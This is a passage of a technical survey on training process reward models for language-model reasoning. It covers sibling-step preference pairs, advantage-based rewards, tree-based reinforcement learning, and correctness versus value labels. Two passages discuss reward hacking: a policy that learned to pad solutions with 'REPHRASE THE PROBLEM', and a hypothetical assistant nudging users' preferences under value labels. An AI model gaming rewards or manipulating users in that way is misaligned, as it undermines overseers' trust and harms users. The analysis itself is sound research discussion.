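### Tree-PLV

He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, built a PRM entirely from comparisons. Their method, Tree-PLV, grows each tree by best-first search. The model samples several candidate first steps and runs eight rollouts from each to give it an ordinary soft label. The search then samples several next steps from the candidate with the highest label, and repeats the process until the solution ends.

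At each branching point, He and colleagues keep a pair of siblings only if their soft labels differ by at least 0.375, or three successes out of eight. They then turn the two steps into two complete solutions. The better step gets one of its own rollouts that ended in the right answer, and the worse step gets one that ended in a wrong answer. If the solutions $y^+$ and $y^-$ diverge at step $d$, the loss is

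$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=d}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+_{1:i}) - r(x, y^-_{1:i})\big)$$

where $x$ is the problem and $r(x, y_{1:i})$ is the PRM's score for the first $i$ steps.

The shirt siblings differ by five successes, so they pass. The preferred solution is 40 × 0.75 = 30, then 30 × 1.10 = 33. The other is 40 − 25 = 15, then 15 × 1.10 = 16.50. The loss has one term that compares A with B and another that compares the two tax steps. The multiplication 15 × 1.10 is correct, but training lowers its score relative to 30 × 1.10 because the step before it is wrong.

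The loss continues past the point where two paths diverge, so it also compares steps that no longer share a prefix. This matters because best-of-N ranks finished solutions, most of which share few steps. Tree-PLV ranks them by the score at the end of each solution.

One of He and colleagues' training pairs shows that the less preferred step can be correct. A bakery makes 12 pies an hour, cuts each into 3 pieces and sells the pieces at $4 each. Both solutions correctly calculate that 12 pies make 36 pieces. The preferred solution then calculates the revenue. The other states that the bakery can make 36 pieces in an hour, which is true but adds nothing, and then miscalculates the cost of a pie. Training still lowers the score of the true statement relative to the revenue calculation.

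For the mathematics tests, He and colleagues made about 100,000 pairs from 6,000 GSM8K training problems and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. They retrained the Math-Shepherd PRM under the same settings. They then used each PRM to select one of 64 solutions per problem.

| Model writing the solutions | Test | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Tree-PLV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 34.0% | 58.3% | 62.7% |
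| | MATH500 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B | GSM8K | 54.5% | 68.0% | 76.1% |
| | MATH500 | 3.4% | 6.6% | 18.2% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 74.9% | 82.8% |
| | MATH500 | 17.0% | 21.2% | 26.8% |
| Mistral-7B tuned on MetaMATH | GSM8K | 83.6% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| | MATH500 | 35.0% | 35.4% | 37.2% |
| WizardMath-7B | GSM8K | 88.9% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| | MATH500 | 38.8% | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Tree-PLV scores highest in every row, with less than a quarter as much training data. Its lead is large for the three general-purpose models and small for the two tuned on mathematics. With WizardMath on MATH500, the lead is two problems out of 500.

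He et al. attribute part of the gain to ranking itself, arguing that training tolerates label noise as long as the relative order of the steps is consistent. The table doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because the Math-Shepherd baseline used hard labels, which discard the success counts. Some of the gain may come from keeping those counts.

Yes-or-no questions make this difference especially large. A completer that guesses at random gets at least one of eight rollouts right 99.6% of the time, so nearly every step gets a hard label of 1. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts, the Math-Shepherd PRM did worse than majority voting for all three general-purpose models, while Tree-PLV beat it by 0.4 to 4.9 points. Soft labels would also have avoided the problem, since a random guesser averages 0.5 rather than 1, but He and colleagues did not test them on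 StrategyQA.

### What eight rollouts can rank

The consistent order that He and colleagues require is hard to achieve. Noise harms a ranking only when it changes the order, but the difference between two estimates contains the errors of both. At a true value of 0.5, the standard error rises from 0.18 for one soft label to 0.25 for the difference between two.

The binomial distribution gives the exact chance of ranking two siblings in the wrong order. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the numbers of successes for siblings with true values of 0.6 and 0.4. The weaker sibling's number of failures, $8 - Y$, has the same distribution as $X$, so $X + (8 - Y)$ is distributed like the number of successes in 16 trials with a success rate of 0.6. The weaker sibling gets the higher estimate if this sum is 7 or less, and leads by Tree-PLV's margin if the sum is 5 or less.

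| True values | Rule for keeping a pair | Stronger sibling preferred | Weaker sibling preferred | Pair dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Any difference | 71.6% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | At least 3 successes | 32.9% | 1.9% | 65.2% |

Here the margin reduces the share of surviving pairs in the wrong order from about one in six to about one in eighteen. But it also removes nearly two thirds of the pairs, many of them correctly ordered. It removes far fewer pairs when the true gap is wide. If the shirt siblings' true values are 0.75 and 0.125, the pair passes 94% of the time.

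The margin helps less when siblings are equally good. Two steps with a true value of 0.5 show different success counts 80% of the time, and their counts differ by three or more 21% of the time. Each pair with a gap that large trains the PRM to prefer one step over another that is just as likely to succeed. Such gaps are less common near the ends of the scale, occurring about 4% of the time for two siblings with true values of 0.1.

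The number of such invented preferences in the training set depends on the mix of siblings. Suppose that in half of the candidate pairs both steps have a value of 0.5, and in the other half one step has a value of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Without a margin, 48% of the pairs kept are between equal steps. A margin of three successes reduces this only to 38%, because it also removes most of the pairs with a real but modest difference.

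More rollouts reduce both errors. With 32 rollouts from each sibling, a 0.4 step scores higher than a 0.6 step 4% of the time, even without a margin. The estimates for two 0.5 steps differ by 0.375 or more only about 0.4% of the time. Raising the margin takes less compute, but He and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the margin at first, then fell when they set it to 0.5. They attribute the fall to losing comparisons between similar steps.

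Invented preferences point in random directions, so they can cancel out. If the PRM sees many similar pairs of equally good steps, roughly half will favour each kind of step, and the best fit is a score gap of zero. Soft labels average out in the same way, so this is not an advantage of ranking. The argument for ranking is stronger when the noise comes from something siblings share, such as the difficulty of the problem.

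### rStar-Math: comparing the best and worst branches

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that search values are too imprecise to serve as scores, but argue that the values can still separate good steps from bad ones. Their process preference model is a PRM trained on the sibling steps with the highest and lowest search values in each tree.

Each step in their trees is a short explanation with Python code, and the search discards any step whose code fails to run. It normally tries eight candidates per step and makes 16 passes through the tree for each problem. In the early rounds, a step's search value is the average result of the passes through it, on the same −1 to 1 scale as in AlphaMath. From the third round on, the existing preference model also supplies a starting value for each new step.

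For each position in a solution, Guan and colleagues take the two candidates with the highest search values and the two with the lowest. The high ones must lead to a right answer and the low ones to a wrong answer. This gives four pairs, which the model learns from through the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2 \times 2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r^{+} - r^{-})\big]$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and the less preferred step, and the average runs over the pairs. Final steps need a different rule, because solutions that agree up to the last step seldom end in different answers. There, Guan and colleagues compare whole solutions instead, taking the two right ones with the highest average search values and the two wrong ones with the lowest.

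Each value may come from only a few rollouts. If 16 passes were spread evenly over eight first steps, each would get two, and later steps would get fewer. With a single rollout each, two equally good siblings of value 0.5 get opposite results half the time. Large gaps are more likely to arise by chance when the highest- and lowest-scoring siblings are picked from a larger group. Even with eight independent rollouts per sibling, the highest and lowest scores among four such siblings differ by at least three successes 59% of the time, and among eight siblings, 91% of the time.

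To test the ranking loss, Guan and colleagues trained a second PRM to predict the search values directly and used both PRMs to guide the same policy's search. They also trained an ORM.

| Reward model | How it chose a solution | MATH | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | Best-of-N | 82.6% | 26.7% | 55.1% | 92.3% |
| PRM predicting search values | Tree search | 88.2% | 46.7% | 62.9% | 94.6% |
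| Process preference model | Tree search | 89.4% | 50.0% | 65.3% | 95.0% |

The preference model beats direct prediction on all seven tests that Guan and colleagues ran, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The largest gap, on the AIME competition, is one problem out of 30. Ranking therefore appears to help a little, although the preference model was trained only on the highest- and lowest-scoring sibling steps, while the direct predictor was trained on every step of selected solutions. The ORM scored lower still, partly because it ranked finished solutions while the other two guided a search.

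Another result from Guan and colleagues bears more directly on noise. Their first-round search made only eight passes per problem, and they attribute that round's weak preference model to the unreliable values that resulted. With the policy held fixed, search guided by that model scored 75.2% on MATH and 35.7% on OlympiadBench. Search guided by the second-round model, trained on data from 16 passes per problem, scored 84.1% and 52.7%. More passes may not explain the whole improvement, because the first round also used a different and much larger model to generate its trees. But both rounds used the same ranking loss, and it did not prevent poor data from weakening the first model.

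*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) had already paired the highest- and lowest-valued candidates at each depth of a tree. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) likewise compared the search values of two next steps after the same partial solution. *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (2024) was more demanding. It ran 500 search iterations per problem, with six candidates at each expansion, and kept only pairs whose values differed by more than 0.7. If the search divides its iterations evenly, each first step gets roughly 80, so the paper's early comparisons rest on far more evidence than rStar-Math's.

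### Teams of agents and medical questions

The same approach has spread from single-model solutions to longer tasks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes several systems that build step-level pairs for agents. One of them, CausalFlow, changes steps in a failed run to find the one that caused the failure, then pairs that step with a validated correction.

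*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) applies sibling comparisons to teams of language-model agents that solve a problem by exchanging messages. One agent might extract the facts, another plan the equations, a third solve them and a fourth check the answer. A step is one agent's message, and its siblings are alternative messages from the same agent after the same conversation.

In one example, 48 tickets, some standard at $35 and the rest VIP at $60, bring in $2,230, and the problem is to find how much more revenue came from VIP tickets than from standard ones. One run correctly gets $410. Another finds the same ticket numbers but calculates the extra revenue from VIP pricing, which is $550. Comparing the messages where such runs diverge shows which agent caused the error.

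Yazdani and colleagues run 40 simulations per training problem, with up to three alternative messages at each point, and score every finished run as 1 or −1. They remove duplicate messages, pair higher-valued siblings with lower-valued ones, however small the difference, and keep at most eight pairs per tree. If the simulations spread evenly, each first message gets about 13, but each third message gets only one or two. The comparisons are therefore least reliable late in the conversation, except at the final message, whose answer a program can check directly.

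The tests of MASPRM used teams of 1.5-billion-parameter agents and a tree search of ten simulations. On GSM8K, the search reached 69.8% with a 1.5-billion-parameter MASPRM and 66.8% with an ORM of the same size. With 7-billion-parameter versions, it reached 82.9% and 68.4%. MASPRM also led on MATH and two multiple-choice sets, by 2 to 3 points at the smaller size and 4 to 8 points at the larger one. When the smaller models only weighted a vote among five finished runs, MASPRM tied with the ORM or trailed it by up to 1.2 points. This fits MASPRM's training, because a tree search ranks siblings at every turn, while a vote ranks only finished answers.

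Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCOAST*, build their trees without running new rollouts from each step. They sample complete answers to about 100,000 biomedical questions, then merge steps that follow the same prefix and have similar meanings. "Rule out pneumonia" and "pneumonia is unlikely here" could become one node. Each node $k$ gets the score

$$y(k) = \alpha\, C(k) + (1-\alpha)\, P(k)$$

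$C(k)$ is the share of finished solutions below the node that are correct, much like a soft label. $P(k)$ measures how close the node is to a correct answer. It is the node's depth divided by the depth of the nearest correct finished solution below it, or 0 if there is none.

Their loss uses the gap between siblings, $\Delta = y(k^+) - y(k^-)$, to set the target probability, $\sigma(\Delta)$, rather than to weight the pairs. The loss is lowest when the difference between the PRM's two scores equals $\Delta$, so the model learns how far apart the siblings are as well as which is better. Since $\Delta$ cannot exceed 1, the target never goes above about 0.73. For the shirt siblings, the target is 0.65 when calculated only from the share of correct finishes, compared with OmegaPRM's 0.8125. A small gap, which may be due to chance, gives a target close to 0.5, whereas Tree-PLV treats every pair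 above its margin as a certain preference.

The choice of score can also narrow the gap between sibling steps. Zhong and colleagues found that closeness to a right answer, used alone, was a better signal than the share of correct finishes. But with closeness, one recovery counts as much as many. In the shirt problem, A is one step into a two-step solution and scores 1/2. If B's single recovery takes three steps in total, B scores 1/3, and the gap falls from 0.625 to 0.17.

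The PRM has 149 million parameters, less than a fiftieth the size of the medical reward models that Zhong and colleagues compared it with. On multiple-choice questions from the datasets used in training, search guided by this PRM beat majority voting by 12.4 points when Gemma-2-9B generated the answers, but trailed it by 9 points with Llama-3.1-8B. A version that predicted node scores directly did slightly worse than the one trained on pairs.

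### Errors that survive the comparison

A rollout from a wrong step reaches the right answer only if the completer repairs the mistake or gets there by accident. Some mistakes are much easier to repair than others. Because this difference comes from the step rather than the shared prefix, subtracting one sibling's success rate from the other's doesn't remove it.

Suppose the policy generates two more first steps for the shirt problem. Sibling C adds the tax first, computing 40 × 1.10 = 44. This is valid because the order of the two multiplications doesn't affect the total, but it is unusual, and the completer often adds the tax again later. Three of eight rollouts succeed. Sibling D computes 40 × 0.25 = 10 and gives $10 as the shirt's new price. This is wrong, but the completer usually corrects the error, since 25% off cannot leave so little, and six of eight rollouts succeed.

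D has three more successes than C, so Tree-PLV keeps the pair and labels D, the wrong step, as preferred. OmegaPRM's target for D is 0.6875. If these rates reflect the true values, more rollouts would only make the wrong preference more certain, because the estimates already match how often the completer succeeds. Requiring a wider margin wouldn't correct the preference either. A different completer might reverse the order.

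A comparison also provides little information when both siblings are wrong. Sibling E is 40 − 0.25 = 39.75, which treats 25% as 25 cents. If the completer corrects this error in four of eight rollouts, E has three more successes than B and becomes the preferred step. The PRM learns to score E above B, which may help a search that must choose between them, but the pair doesn't show that both steps are wrong.

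rStar-Math's extra conditions don't exclude such pairs. E does lead to a right answer in some rollouts, and B leads to wrong ones. The code check doesn't catch them either, since Python will subtract 25 or 0.25 from 40 without an error.

Pairs in which both steps are wrong are most common where the policy is weakest. If the policy writes a correct next step 30% of the time, two independently sampled siblings are both wrong 49% of the time, and only 42% of pairs contain one correct and one wrong step. Sampling more candidates raises the chance that at least one is correct, but four candidates are still all wrong 24% of the time.

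## Progress or correctness: what a rollout label measures

Sibling D can get a high label despite its false price of $10, even with no sampling error. A rollout label estimates the value of a prefix under a particular completer, not whether the newest step is true.

A step can also be true without making progress. Suppose sibling F reads "The shirt costs $40, with 25% off and 10% tax." The completer is no closer to the answer, so the value after F is the value of the problem alone, say 0.5. Sibling E, which takes off 25 cents instead of 25%, also has a value of 0.5, so an accurate restatement and a false price get the same soft label.

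Changing the completer changes the labels without changing whether the steps are correct. A completer that always detects an impossible price would raise the values of D and E towards 1, while one that never rechecks earlier steps would lower them to 0. If the second completer also tended to add the tax twice, the value of the valid sibling C would fall too.

### Subtracting the value of the prefix

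Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, accept that rollouts don't measure truth and argue that process rewards shouldn't try to. They want the reward to measure progress, meaning the change in the chance of success that a step produces. Reinforcement learning already has a name for this, the advantage:

$$A^{\mu}(s, a) = Q^{\mu}(s, a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the prefix, $a$ is the next step, and $\mu$ is the completer, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. The value is $V^{\mu}(s)$ before the step and $Q^{\mu}(s, a)$ after it.

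If the siblings are a fair sample of what the completer would write next, the average of their values estimates their parent's value. For the six shirt siblings, that average is 0.5.

| Sibling | First step | Correct? | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 × 0.75 = 30 | Yes | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| B | 40 − 25 = 15 | No | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| C | 40 × 1.10 = 44 (tax first) | Yes | 0.375 | −0.125 |
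| D | 40 × 0.25 = 10, as the new price | No | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| E | 40 − 0.25 = 39.75 | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| F | Restates the problem | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |

An advantage of zero suits a step that does nothing, but step E also gets zero. Steps A and D tie for the highest advantage, and step C has a negative advantage even though it is valid. The subtraction matters when a developer compares steps that follow different prefixes.

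Rearranging the formula gives $Q = V + A$, so a step's raw value $Q$ combines the prefix's chance of success, $V$, with the change the step makes to it, $A$. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a beam search can keep only two prefixes. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but follows a promising prefix, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker prefix. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and drops the weaker prefix, including the step that improved it.

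That may be reasonable, because the promising prefix may still be more likely to succeed. Setlur and colleagues argue that ranking by value alone can limit exploration, because a small beam can soon fill up with continuations of the same few prefixes. They therefore rank candidates by $Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress.

### Paying for empty steps

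Raw values cause a different problem in reinforcement learning if the policy receives the value of each prefix as a reward. Sibling A followed by the correct tax step receives 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. If the policy restates the problem first, it receives another 0.5 without making progress.

With advantages, both versions earn 0.5 in total. The reason is that the advantages along a solution telescope:

$$\sum_{h} A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = \text{outcome} - V^{\mu}(\text{problem})$$

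The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of the problem before any steps doesn't depend on what the policy generates, so padding the solution can't raise the total reward. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves more generally that any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward, while values can lead to worse policies.

Setlur and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained with raw values from a strong completer. The model learned to open its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never recovered. When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it rephrased the question, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

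They point out that an ideal update, which compared every possible next step at once, would give the same result with values as with advantages. Real training samples only a few steps, so a restatement with a value of 0.9 gets a large reward each time it appears, even if every alternative would also have scored 0.9.

### Why the policy's own advantages add nothing

The obvious completer is the policy itself, but Setlur and colleagues show that this choice gains nothing over rewarding the final answer. Their training update for a prefix $s$ is

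$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction that makes step $a$ more likely, and the second factor sets how far to move. Using only the $Q^{\pi}$ term gives ordinary training on final answers.

Now set $\mu = \pi$, so that $A^{\mu} = Q^{\pi} - V^{\pi}$. The term $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same for every next step, and it drops out:

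$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, V^{\pi}(s)\big] = V^{\pi}(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = V^{\pi}(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

No update can make every next step more likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1. The remaining update is $(1+\alpha)$ times the outcome-only update, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

This result applies to exact advantages and average updates. Step-by-step estimates from a few noisy samples can still make training steadier than a single reward for the whole solution, but they don't change the average direction of the policy update.

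A different completer can change the direction of training because the update credits each step only with its own progress. If the update also credited the step with all later progress, the sum would telescope to the outcome, and the choice of completer wouldn't matter.

### Completers that are too strong or too weak

A weak completer fails from nearly every prefix, so nearly every advantage is close to zero. A very strong one succeeds from nearly every prefix, with the same result. Setlur and colleagues express this as a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy:

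$$\text{improvement} \gtrsim \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi}\, A^{\mu}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\, A^{\mu}(s,a)\, A^{\pi}(s,a)\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The variance is large when the completer distinguishes clearly between the policy's candidate steps. The second term is negative when the completer favours steps from which the policy does badly. (The last lines of the paper's proof have a minus sign before this term, but the earlier derivation and the surrounding explanation require a plus.) Neither term requires the completer to be better than the policy, so a weaker model can qualify.

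One simple way to adjust a completer's strength is best-of-$K$, in which the policy tries $K$ times and succeeds if any attempt is right. If the policy's value after a step is $q$, the best-of-$K$ value is $1 - (1-q)^K$. The table applies this formula to sibling steps A and B from the shirt problem, and to two steps on a hard problem, a correct one with a value of 0.05 and a wrong one with a value of 0.01.

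| $K$ | Gap between A and B | Gap on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

No single completer strength works for every problem. With $K = 32$, the completer almost always solves the shirt problem whichever step came first, but it suits the hard problem well.

The formula also always increases with $q$, so it never changes the order of two siblings, and D stays above C for every $K$. A best-of-$K$ completer can widen or narrow the gaps between steps, but only a completer with different abilities can reverse a preference for a wrong step.

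Setlur and colleagues tested the effect of completer strength in a toy task, where a small network had to write sequences containing a hidden run of five symbols. They could set the completer's strength directly and compute its advantages almost exactly. Adding these advantages to the outcome reward brought the network to perfect accuracy in 350 training iterations, and they report that it was ten times as sample-efficient as outcome reward alone. It helped only when the completer was of intermediate strength. With weaker or stronger completers, most advantages were close to zero.

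### The gains in search and training

For the main experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained PRMs to predict values from 20 rollouts per prefix and computed advantages from the predictions. They call the result a process advantage verifier (PAV). The policies were Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which they had tuned on MATH.

Beam search guided by a PAV was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions. It needed 1.5 to 5 times less computation according to the paper's abstract, but 5 to 10 times less according to the results section. Some of that gain comes from the search itself. In a closer comparison, with beam search guided by the policy's values alone, adding the advantage term cut computation by a factor of eight for the 9-billion-parameter model.

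A best-of-4 completer did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32 for the smallest policy. When the team used the three models as completers for one another, search with the 27-billion-parameter policy worked best when the advantages came from the 9-billion-parameter model. This fits the prediction that a weaker completer can help a stronger policy.

In reinforcement learning, adding PAV rewards raised final-answer accuracy over outcome reward alone by more than 6% according to the abstract, and by more than 7% according to the results section. It also required five to six times fewer training samples. The 2-billion-parameter completer worked best for both trained policies, even though both surpassed it within a few updates. The accuracy gain is substantial compared with the 1 or 2% from earlier attempts to use automatic PRMs as training rewards, but the paper reports no count of wrong steps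 for these experiments.

### Training directly on tree advantages

A PAV is a learned model, so it makes prediction errors. If the policy is already sampling solutions during training, a developer can compute advantages from those samples without a PRM. VinePPO (2024) does this with fresh rollouts from each step, but *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that VinePPO's computation grows roughly with the square of the solution's length.

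TreeRL reuses one set of samples for both purposes. It starts six solutions to a problem, finds the two words in each that the policy was least sure of, and writes two new endings from each of those points. This produces 30 finished solutions for about the same number of generated tokens as 16 separate ones. The value $V(s)$ of a step is the share of finished solutions below it that are right, and its reward is

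$$R(s) = \frac{\big(V(s) - V(\text{root})\big) + \big(V(s) - V(\text{parent})\big)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first difference compares the step with the policy's overall success rate on the problem, and the second is the advantage. Dividing by the square root of $n$, the number of finished solutions below the step, compensates for shared steps appearing many times in the training data.

If each shirt sibling has eight finished solutions below it, A and D both get a reward of 0.18 and C gets −0.09, so TreeRL would train the policy towards the false $10 price and away from C, which is valid.

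On six mathematics and coding tests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.5% after TreeRL and 41.6% after training on separate solutions with outcome reward. Most of this difference may come from more training data. When Hou and colleagues kept the tree rewards but trained on only 16 of the 30 solutions, the average was about 41.3%, no better than training on separate solutions. The gradient argument would predict this, since the tree rewards are the policy's own advantages. TreeRL's practical benefit may therefore be that it produces more usable solutions from the same number of tokens, though its sampling takes about twice as long.

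Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to agents that answer questions with a search engine. Their method, Tree-GRPO, builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at a problem and rewards each according to how far it beats the group's average. Tree-GRPO makes the comparison twice, once within each tree and once across all trees, and adds the results:

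$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{tree}}}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{tree}}} + \frac{R - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{all}}}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{all}}}$$

Every step of an attempt gets the same number, but steps can still end up with different credit. Suppose two attempts share their first web search and then diverge, and only one finds the answer. Within the tree, the successful attempt gets +1 and the other gets −1. These signals roughly cancel on the shared search, leaving only the steps that differ to be rewarded or penalized.

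With a 3-billion-parameter model and questions that need several searches, ordinary GRPO scored 31.8%. Tree sampling with only the comparison across trees scored 33.8%, and adding the comparison within trees raised this to 36.8%. In this setting, the step-level signal seems to help beyond providing extra samples. But using only the comparison within trees made training collapse when each tree held just three attempts, because three results are too few for a reliable baseline.

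*Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lyu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares siblings directly in problems with images. Its trees branch where the model refers back to the image, so siblings can follow different interpretations of it. Each sibling's advantage is its value minus the average of the siblings' values, divided by their standard deviation. In the shirt problem, A and D get about +1.15 and C gets about −0.58.

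Dividing by the standard deviation hides how large the differences were. With two siblings, values of 0.9 and 0.1 become +1 and −1, and so do 0.51 and 0.49. This keeps the training signal from fading when all the attempts look alike, a problem Lyu and colleagues observed with GRPO, but it also gives full weight to differences that may be due to chance. On a geometry dataset, Lyu and colleagues' method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 2.89% over GRPO.

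### Two meanings of a good step

Setlur and colleagues say that process rewards exist to improve final answers. A policy may need simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover a solution, and a reward for correctness would discourage them. On this view, D's high score is not a defect as long as the policy can use D to reach $33.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team take the opposite position in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They define a PRM as a model that evaluates whether the current step is correct, which is fixed once the step is written. They call a model that predicts future success a value model, and they regard training a PRM on rollouts as confusing the two. They therefore object to soft labels, which are low for correct steps on hard problems and so make it harder for the model to learn what separates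 correct steps from wrong ones.

"The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning" shows that the two targets produce different models. It compares PRMs trained on the same 860,000 solutions, labelled once with rollouts and once by having a large language model judge each step. The PRM trained on rollout labels was slightly better at picking right answers from eight attempts, averaging 65.9% against 65.3% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. It was worse at finding first errors on ProcessBench, with an average F1 of 40.1 against 46.5.

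Each side has evidence for its own use of the scores. Value is the wrong target for checking a solution that someone will rely on, because D would pass even if a model predicted value perfectly. But correctness alone is not enough to steer a search, since F is correct and makes no progress toward an answer. Zhang and colleagues concede that value models suit search better, and they suggest combining the two kinds of score. When they built solutions by always taking the step their 72-billion-parameter PRM scored as most likely to be correct, the result was 66.6%, practically the same as the 66.5% from choosing among whole solutions with an ORM.

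Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, built such a combination. Their model, BiRM, has two outputs that share one network. One predicts whether each step is correct, using labels from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The other predicts value, using eight rollouts per step. The score for a partial solution is

$$f(s) = g(s) + \beta\, h(s)$$

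where $g$ combines the correctness scores so far, $h$ is the predicted value and $\beta$ is a weight. If both predictions were perfect and $\beta$ were 1, A would score 1.75, C 1.375 and D 0.75. The valid steps would rank above the wrong ones, and D would overtake C only if $\beta$ exceeded about 2.7. The restatement F would score 1.5 and still beat C, since the sum rewards value and not progress.

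In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 512 attempts per problem, selecting answers with BiRM gave 63.4% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 58.4% for a PRM trained only on correctness and 60.4% for one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. When Chen and colleagues compared how well the models found errors, the correctness model did better on early steps and the model trained on rollout labels did better on later ones. A likely reason is that the completer has many steps left to recover from an early mistake, while a late mistake usually determines the final answer.

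### Whether value labels keep the safety benefit

The safety case for process supervision depended on people approving each step on its own merits, but a value label scores a step by the outcomes that follow it. Under value labels, the hypothetical assistant described by Uesato and colleagues would get a high label for nudging its user's preferences if doing so usually left the user satisfied.

The gradient result shows that a policy trained on its own exact advantages has the same incentives as one trained on final answers. Using a different model to complete the rollouts changes the update, but the added term still comes from final answers. It favours steps from which that model reaches the right answer, whether or not the steps themselves are correct.

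A learned PRM can make matters worse. Outcome rewards are hard to exploit when the program that checks the answer is trustworthy, as *VeriGate* points out, while a PRM can be biased or badly calibrated. A PRM trained on value labels therefore keeps the aim of outcome supervision but replaces a reliable checker with a less reliable one. Hou and colleagues call TreeRL's signals "inherently resistant to reward hacking" because they involve no reward model. That removes one thing to exploit, but TreeRL could still reward D.

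Zhang and colleagues found signs that existing PRMs behave like outcome models. For four of the PRMs they examined, the last step, which usually states the answer, got the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. They attribute this to developers tuning PRMs on best-of-N results. A simpler explanation for PRMs trained on rollouts is that a solution's value is exactly 0 once it has ended in a wrong answer, so an accurate value model should give that step its lowest score.

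Value labels can still favour sound reasoning when wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, as in much grade-school arithmetic. This depends on the type of problem, not on anyone having judged the steps correct, and the ProcessBench annotations showed that it becomes less reliable as problems get harder.

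## Training the model and combining its step scores

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model that developers train to output a score at the end of each step. The model processes the problem and solution from left to right, so its internal state at any word depends only on the text up to that point. A single pass over a finished solution is therefore enough to score every step, as Lightman and colleagues point out.

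### Reading out a score

One way to get the score is to have the model predict an extra token after each step. *Math-Shepherd* reserves two tokens for this, one meaning "has potential" and the other "no potential". If the network gives them raw scores of $z_+$ and $z_-$, the step's score is

$$r = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}} = \sigma(z_+ - z_-)$$

The other way is to replace the layer that predicts words with a small one that outputs a single number. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team used two linear layers, which take the network's state at the last token of each step as input. Applying $\sigma$ to that number gives the same kind of score as the first method.

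In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) got better results from predicting a token than from outputting a score directly, especially on MATH. But their direct version also split each solution into separate training examples, which they suspect made learning harder, so the output layer may not explain the difference.

The choice of starting model can matter more. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) trained PRMs from six different models and used each to choose among 128 solutions per MATH500 problem. An instruction-tuned mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters beat an untuned one with 7 billion by 2.4 to 3.2 points. Without instruction tuning, the smaller model did 9 to 14 points worse.

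### What each loss makes the score mean

The standard loss is cross-entropy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for hard and soft labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the label of step $t$ and $r_t$ is the PRM's score for it. Over many similar steps, the score that minimises this loss is their average label, so the choice of label determines what the score means. With human labels, the score is the probability that an annotator would call the step correct. With soft labels, it is the step's value, $p$. With hard labels, it is the probability that at least one of $N$ rollouts succeeds, $1-(1-p)^N$.

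In the shirt problem, a PRM that learned soft labels perfectly would give 0.75 to sibling A, which correctly takes off 25%, and 0.125 to sibling B, which takes off $25. One that learned hard labels from eight rollouts would give A almost 1 and B 0.66.

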